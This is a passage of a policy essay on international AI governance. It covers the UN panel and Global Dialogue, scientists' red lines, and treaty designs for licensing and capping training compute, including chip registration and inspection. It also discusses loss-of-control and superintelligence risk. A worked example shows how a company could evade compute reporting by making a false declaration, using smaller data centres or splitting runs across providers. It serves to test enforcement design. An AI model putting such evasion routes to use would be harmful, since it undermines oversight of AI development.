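Appointing members who work for developers does not solve this problem. An employee of Google DeepMind may know about an unreleased model, but she would still owe her employer confidentiality while serving in a personal capacity. She can help the panel interpret what is public. To learn the rest, the panel would need national laws that require developers to report test results and incidents, and that let panel members see the reports in confidence.

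### The Global Dialogue

The General Assembly created a yearly meeting alongside the panel, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. Governments had their own high-level segment. Companies, academics and campaigners could join the plenary and the thematic discussions, and anyone could send written comments beforehand. The founding resolution opens the meeting to "all relevant stakeholders" and, unlike the rules for the UN cyber talks, has no clause that lets a single state block an organisation. Because the Dialogue cannot make rules, states had less reason to restrict who takes part.

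The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). Governments were the only group to give first priority to capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire the computing power, skills and institutions they need to use AI. Most of the other groups ranked safety first.

The difference is easy to overstate. Respondents could choose up to four of seven priorities, so nobody had to pick between safety and capacity-building. The technology industry association CCIA (2026) chose both, along with social implications and the compatibility of different countries' rules. It did not choose human rights, open-source AI, or transparency and human oversight. The respondents were also volunteers, not a representative sample.

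Still, the governments' answer makes sense, because most of them have no frontier developer at home and worry about depending on foreign ones. When the General Assembly appointed the panel, China urged it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". A safety treaty would probably have to offer these governments something in return, as the ozone treaty did with its fund.

In *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholars Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew, José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Fleur Johns compared the statements that delegations made in Geneva and complained that "dialogues are not concurrent monologues". The EU, Australia and Uruguay based their statements on human rights law, but neither Japan's statement nor the one from the Group of 77 developing countries and China mentioned human rights. The scholars found little agreement on basic principles, and few ideas about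 where governments could stop AI from becoming a threat to peace. Access to the technology was the only theme they thought could lead to commitments.

Their description is accurate, though the General Assembly never gave the Dialogue power to make rules. The second session, in New York in May 2027, will be a better test because its co-chairs have to negotiate "common understandings" among governments. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement that led to both the panel and the Dialogue.

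Large companies can also take part through a more exclusive body. The ITU planned to open its AI for Good Global Commission in Geneva the day after the Dialogue ended, according to Common Dreams. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, co-chairs it with the president of Rwanda, and the members include the head of Amazon and a co-founder of Anthropic. Salesforce's chief scientist, Silvio Savarese, sits on the scientific panel.

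### Scientists and employees acting on their own

Since 2023, leading scientists from China and the West, including Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, have met on their own initiative in a series called the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross. For example, no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, or help anyone build weapons of mass destruction. Later meetings in Venice and Shanghai also produced statements.

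It is hard to show that these statements changed any policy. Two months after the Beijing meeting, companies at the Seoul summit made a similar-sounding promise to define intolerable risks, but Anthropic and OpenAI had published policies of that kind in 2023, before the red lines existed. The clearest influence is through people, since Bengio now co-chairs the UN panel. That is also a reason for caution, because a few well-connected scientists may be setting the agenda in several places. Tucker and colleagues suspect something similar, noting that the panel's emphasis on catastrophic risk matches the research interests of its most prominent members.

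A Cold War example shows what stronger evidence would look like. In 1962 American, British and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference, part of a series of private meetings on nuclear weapons, proposed sealed automatic stations to detect underground nuclear tests. That December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took up the idea in a letter to President Kennedy. But the two countries could not agree on inspections, and the 1963 test ban treaty did not cover underground tests. No comparable official document traces a government's AI proposal to the scientists' dialogues.

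On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The letter may have made it easier for company heads to back a slowdown that September by showing how many employees were worried, but the order of events does not prove it. The government has done less of what the signatories asked, and the White House accord set no limit on the pace of development.

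The signatories had one advantage over the UN panel in that some of them work with unreleased models every day. But confidentiality agreements limit what employees can reveal, so a public letter can show that they are worried without giving outsiders the evidence. The whistleblower channels that governments promised in Paris in November could carry that evidence if they lead to a public body with the expertise to assess it.

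## Proposals for binding AI developers and researchers by treaty

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 asked for tools to slow AI development but did not draft rules for using them. Other people have drafted such rules. The two most detailed designs, a 2023 plan to certify countries and a 2025 draft agreement to prevent superintelligence, would both bind companies and researchers through states. Other writers want companies to sign the agreement themselves. No government has adopted any of these ideas.

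### Certifying countries, not companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would agree minimum safety standards with national regulators. It would certify countries whose laws meet those standards and whose regulators can enforce them. A laboratory in Tokyo, for example, would answer only to the Japanese regulator, and the organisation would audit that regulator's work.

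Aviation already works much like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well governments supervise their airlines but cannot ground a plane. If the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) finds that a country's supervision falls short of ICAO standards, it can stop that country's airlines from flying to the United States. An airline with a perfect safety record can lose its New York route because its government employs too few inspectors. It therefore has a reason to lobby for more of them.

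For AI, the penalty would be lost trade. Members would refuse goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country, and could also refuse to sell that country advanced chips. In the strictest version, a country would have to write these bans into its own law to get a certificate. Punishing a rule-breaker would then take less political will than usual, because a government would have to change its law to avoid doing so. The ozone treaty made its trade ban compulsory for the same reason.

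Customs officers can find a drum of CFCs, but they cannot tell which AI model wrote the software in a car's brakes. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. The ban could probably keep out a foreign chatbot that sells subscriptions, but it would do little to stop a product that an engineer designed with help from an uncertified model.

Leaving supervision to national regulators also protects trade secrets. International inspectors who examined a leading laboratory closely enough to judge its safety would learn how it trains its models, and their home governments might learn too. But the organisation would then get most of its information about a laboratory from that laboratory's own government. Countries without the necessary experts could ask the organisation to monitor their companies.

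The plan covers only civilian AI, so it would not apply to a model that a government builds for its army or intelligence services. Two of its twelve authors worked at Microsoft, which the rules would have covered.

### One training rule, from the treaty to a manager

Trager and colleagues suggest separate licences for large models, for the companies that train them and for data centres. They measure a model's size by the number of arithmetic operations its training takes. Their example of a threshold is 10²⁴ operations, a 1 followed by 24 zeros. The chain of duties could look like this:

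| Who | Duty |
|---|---|
| Country | Forbid unlicensed training above 10²⁴ operations |
| Company | Get a licence first, and describe the data, chips and training method |
| Cloud provider with more than 1,000 advanced chips | Refuse unlicensed customers and report large training runs |
| Manager | Sign a truthful declaration, or face a fine or prison |

Trager and colleagues leave penalties to national law, so the manager's duty is an addition to their plan.

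Suppose a company rents 2,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 15 days, or about 1.3 million seconds. Each chip can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the low precision common in training, and manages about half of that in practice. The run takes:

2,000 chips × 10¹⁵ operations × 1.3 million seconds = 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations

This is more than two and a half times the threshold. But the manager in charge does not want to wait three months for a licence, so she declares that the run will take only 8 × 10²³ operations, which would not require one.

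The cloud provider can count hours of chip use. Even at full speed, H100s need about 139,000 chip-hours to do 10²⁴ operations, so the law can require a report on any customer who passes that figure. The company passes it on the third day and has used 720,000 chip-hours by the end. The regulator asks for the training records, finds the true total and prosecutes the manager for the false declaration.

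A fine might not deter the company. If skipping the wait is worth $10 million and the company expects regulators to catch one case in four, any fine below $40 million is worth risking. The manager would find it much harder to accept the risk of prison as part of doing business.

The international organisation never contacts the company or the manager. It asks the regulator how many reports it received and how it handled them, and can withdraw the country's certificate if the regulator has ignored them.

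### How a company could escape the rule

The company could move to an uncertified country, but it would then lose its supply of chips and its customers in member states. That would deter a business that sells worldwide much more than one that sells mainly at home, in a country that makes its own chips.

A company could avoid the rules more cheaply by staying where it is and using smaller data centres. A data centre with exactly 1,000 H100s would be exempt from the provider's duties in this example, yet it could finish the same run in 30 days. The company could also divide the work among six large providers at 120,000 chip-hours each, so that none had to report it. Trager and colleagues foresee both problems. They note that defining a data centre by its total computing power may be better, and that regulators could use providers' reports to spot split runs. For these measures to work in this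 example, the limits would have to be much lower, and someone would have to add up the reports.

Licensing also works badly for open-weight models, because running or adapting one takes far fewer chips than training it did. A regulator could require licensees to keep model weights secret, but that would amount to a ban on large open-weight models. Countries that rely on those models would resist the requirement, and it would not help if someone stole a model.

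The hardest case is a government that ignores a company's violations because the company is a national champion. Losing its certificate would do a small country serious harm. But if the United States or China ignored the rules, every other member would have to cut itself off from one of the two main sources of advanced AI. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the strict version could collapse if a few large markets left. The organisation would be under great pressure to find that a powerful country had complied.

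### A treaty to stop the largest training runs

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, also use the figure of 10²⁴ operations in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), but as the threshold for a ban. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and argue that it could cause human extinction because nobody knows how to make it share human aims. Their draft agreement would halt progress towards it, possibly for decades. An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), drew on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties to draft a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development.

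The United States and China would run the agreement through a council on which each has a veto. Other powerful states could join the council later, but companies would have no seat. A technical body would apply these limits:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No permission needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval beforehand, then monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden |

For models that existed before the agreement, further training could not exceed 10²³ operations. The ban is severe, since DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

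### Finding the chips and watching them

The limits depend on governments knowing where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would have to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and place it in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so Scher and colleagues accept leaving smaller clusters unmonitored. Countries would update their registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would still count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

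Intelligence agencies can find a data centre with 100,000 advanced chips from its size and electricity use, and probably one with 10,000. Scher and colleagues think finding clusters of fewer than 100 chips could be quite difficult. New chips are easier to track because very few factories can make the best ones. Inspectors would track each chip from the factory to its data centre, but they would have more factories to watch as China's domestic industry grows.

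Inspectors would then have to distinguish training, which the draft limits, from running an existing model, which it allows. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a model does, so slow cables between them can prevent it. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure electricity use, and rerun part of a declared job to see whether it gives the declared result. Devices built into the chips might eventually replace most visits, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure ones would take two to five years to develop.

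The draft assumed that inspectors could concentrate on training, because in 2025 Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to help much in building superintelligence. That assumption is weaker now that AI systems do a growing share of research at the leading laboratories. Inspectors would also have to look at what people ask existing models to do, which is harder to check and much more intrusive. Scher and colleagues warned that delay would have this effect.

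### One laboratory and one scientist

Under this agreement, a leading laboratory could keep its chips and continue selling access to its existing models, but it would have to cancel its next model. To train anything above 10²² operations, it would have to show its code and data to the technical body and use only methods on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be present and approve the run. The technical body could grant exceptions for work such as medical AI or self-driving cars.

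Laboratories would have reason to worry that their secrets could leak. The draft restricts copying and disclosure of what inspectors see, but another clause requires the technical body to pass everything it receives to the American and Chinese governments. Trager and colleagues designed their plan to avoid this kind of information sharing.

If a scientist at the laboratory studies ways to train models with less computing power, the agreement's research division could classify her work as prohibited. She could then no longer do, publish or teach it, and nobody could fund it. Her government would have to set a penalty severe enough to deter her. A footnote suggests that governments could consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

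A researcher could move to a permitted field, such as AI for drug discovery, but officials might still track where she worked and interview her about her old research. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. They cite a kinder precedent, a centre set up in 1994 to give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work.

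The scientist would gain some protection too. If she learned of a secret project, she could report it to the technical body, any confidentiality agreement forbidding this would be void, and member states would offer her family asylum. These protections are much stronger than the reporting channels governments promised in Paris in November 2026.

### Cheating by the countries in charge

A company would find it harder to escape this agreement by moving abroad, since members would refuse to sell advanced chips to countries outside it. A member could leave with a year's notice, but would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters first. If a forbidden project went ahead, any member with credible evidence could act against it, normally starting with sanctions. As a last resort, it could launch cyberattacks or bomb the data centre, and the other members would agree not to retaliate.

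The draft is weakest against the two countries that would run it, the United States and China. Inspecting a suspected secret site requires the council's consensus, so either country could veto an inspection on its own territory. Each would still have to rely on its spies and the threat of force. The council would review military strikes only after they happened, and either founding member could block a finding against itself.

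Public models also remain a gap. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people using models already public, so their draft limits only how much further training those models receive. But a group with 16 H100s, which inspectors would not monitor, could reach the limit of 10²³ operations in about ten weeks.

### Should a treaty ban research?

Scher and colleagues call research restrictions "normally a bad idea" but argue that a limit on computing power would not last without them. By the estimate they use, better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. After four years at that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations to train would take about 1.2 × 10²², and sixteen H100s could train it in nine days instead of two years.

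Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven on its own. If such methods kept appearing, governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers or give up the limit. Restricting a few thousand specialists is arguably less oppressive than that, which is the best argument for a research ban.

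Academic freedom is the most obvious objection. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, scientific research "shall be free of constraint", although governments may limit that freedom when necessary and proportionate. The MIRI draft extends to lectures and published papers, and could cover much of machine learning. Most restrictions on dangerous science have been much narrower. In 1975 biologists meeting at Asilomar, California, agreed to avoid certain genetic experiments, and in 2014 the US government paused funding for some work that could make viruses spread more easily.

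The First Amendment, which protects free speech, poses a particular difficulty in the United States. Scher and colleagues cite the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which treats information about making nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it is produced, even by a private citizen. In 1979 the government won a court order that stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule was constitutional.

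In 2000 a federal appeals court ruled in *Junger v. Daley*, a case about encryption software, that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The ruling left open the possibility of regulating what code does. A ban on running a particular training method might therefore survive in court, but a ban on describing it would be much harder to defend.

Defining the forbidden work may be harder still. The draft restricts better training methods for general-purpose AI if they would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance". In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI on human judgements of its behaviour, partly to make systems safer. It later helped make ChatGPT useful enough to attract millions of customers. An official in 2017 could not easily have known whether to ban the method,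 and officials will face the same difficulty with some safety research now.

The draft lets researchers ask in advance whether their work is allowed, which would help. But if waiting posed a security risk, the head of the technical body could immediately change which research is restricted, for up to 30 days. A scientist should not face prison for work that was legal the week before. It would be fairer to send a formal notice to anyone doing newly restricted work and punish only those who ignored it.

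A narrower ban would be easier to defend. The draft's list includes training methods designed to evade the limits on computing power, and the purpose of such work is usually easier to establish. Banning only those methods would leave most of the field unrestricted, but ordinary research would still steadily make the limits obsolete, so governments would have to lower them regularly.

### Letting companies sign

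In *The AI power paradox*, the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman (2023) argue that treaties among states alone will fail because governments "neither understand nor control AI". They want technology companies to attend international summits and sign any AI agreement. States would keep a final veto and decide some matters alone. Scientists, trade unions and campaigners would also take part.

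They add a Geotechnology Stability Board, modelled on the body that central banks and finance ministries use to watch for threats to the financial system. It would work directly with the largest AI companies. It could also take down an extremely dangerous model posted online, or direct national authorities to do so, which they admit is a form of censorship. Neither the certification plan nor the MIRI draft includes a comparable power over models that are already public.

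One argument for including companies is that private investment in AI far exceeds government investment. The US government invested about $3.3 billion in non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI balance of power*, though the two figures do not measure quite the same thing. Negotiators who set a training limit without the companies' help could easily choose one that is pointless or impossible to check.

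A company's signature could also survive a change of government in its home country. Three American developers signed the Paris declaration in November 2026, although the United States did not. Governments could supplement the treaty with a separate agreement for companies, as they did for Intelsat.

The main argument against giving companies a formal role is that nobody elected them. Bremmer and Suleyman concede that companies lack the legitimacy of states and warn about regulatory capture, but they don't explain how to prevent capture. Suleyman was running an AI company, Inflection AI, when their article appeared. Somebody would also have to choose which companies sign, and if only the largest signed, they could shape the rules to suit themselves.

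Bremmer's later writing gives another reason for caution. GZERO Media's *Why governments vs big tech is the wrong question* introduces his essay on the "frightening fusion" of technology companies' power with state power. If a company works closely with its government, giving both a seat would in effect give that country two voices, while most countries would have only one.

The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies wood, divides its members into environmental, social and economic chambers with equal votes, so companies cannot pass a standard alone. Trager and colleagues mention the council as a model and want technical experts and civil society on the board of the organisation they propose. Equal chambers would suit a body that sets testing standards, but would work much less well for a treaty that can halt a company's main business, because the company would be voting on its own restrictions.

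### The debate in December 2026

Some company leaders now ask for binding laws, though mainly domestic ones. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that governments should regulate AI much as the FAA regulates aircraft, with compulsory technical testing. He named four risks that tests should cover: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research (Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026)). The framework that Anthropic (2026) published that month would also require developers to disclose incidents and be accountable to the government.

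Under that framework, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, each developer would hire at least one independent evaluator to review its tests and risk reports. Developers would choose their own evaluators, which would create the same risks as in carbon-credit auditing.

Amodei went further in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed that evaluators work inside laboratories, that the government be able to block risky training, and that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. His plan is for American legislation, but it would give the United States the kind of regulator that Trager and colleagues' organisation is meant to certify. China would need one too, or American companies would complain that only they had to wait.

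On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported. A laboratory could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. The suggested measure was perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Developers can track perplexity during training, so they could use it to decide when to stop more precisely than they could with a limit on computing operations.

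Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that limiting it would push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. A model can become much more capable that way without predicting text any better. His objection is strong enough that perplexity should not be the only limit in a treaty. Because of antitrust law, governments would probably also have to write any agreed limits into law.

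On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. A year is very little time to negotiate a binding treaty. The Council of Europe's negotiators took about two years to agree on a much looser text, and China did not take part.

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, written for the London research institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) doubt that a strong agreement is possible now. They argue that the United States has no reason to bind its companies internationally when it can regulate them at home, and that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential models. Rapid progress may therefore have to wait for a crisis, such as AI failures that freeze financial markets or the loss of control over a system.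 They think limited cooperation on narrow subjects is possible before then.

They recommend preparing now by writing treaty texts, agreeing on unacceptable risks, giving national AI safety institutes formal powers for a crisis, and setting up direct lines between rival governments. They also want developers to share more information with governments, because the companies hold most of the data on AI failures. The response to Chernobyl supports this advice. In September 1986, five months after the explosion, governments adopted two treaties covering warnings and emergency help in nuclear accidents, based on guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency had already written. A binding convention on the safety of power stations took until 1994.

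Scher and colleagues would reply that a crisis may come too late. After a reactor accident there is time to improve other reactors, but they think a superintelligent system could leave nobody able to respond. By the time a smaller AI disaster made governments want an agreement, millions more chips might have spread around the world and training might have become much cheaper, making the agreement harder to enforce. The disagreement is partly about how likely extinction is, and experts' estimates differ enormously.

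The two positions are closer on what to do first. Scher and colleagues also think a full agreement is impossible today, and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. Governments could register large chip clusters and require cloud providers to report big training runs without settling how dangerous superintelligence is. After several years of this, a regulator would know far better where its country's chips were than one that had to find them all in 120 days.
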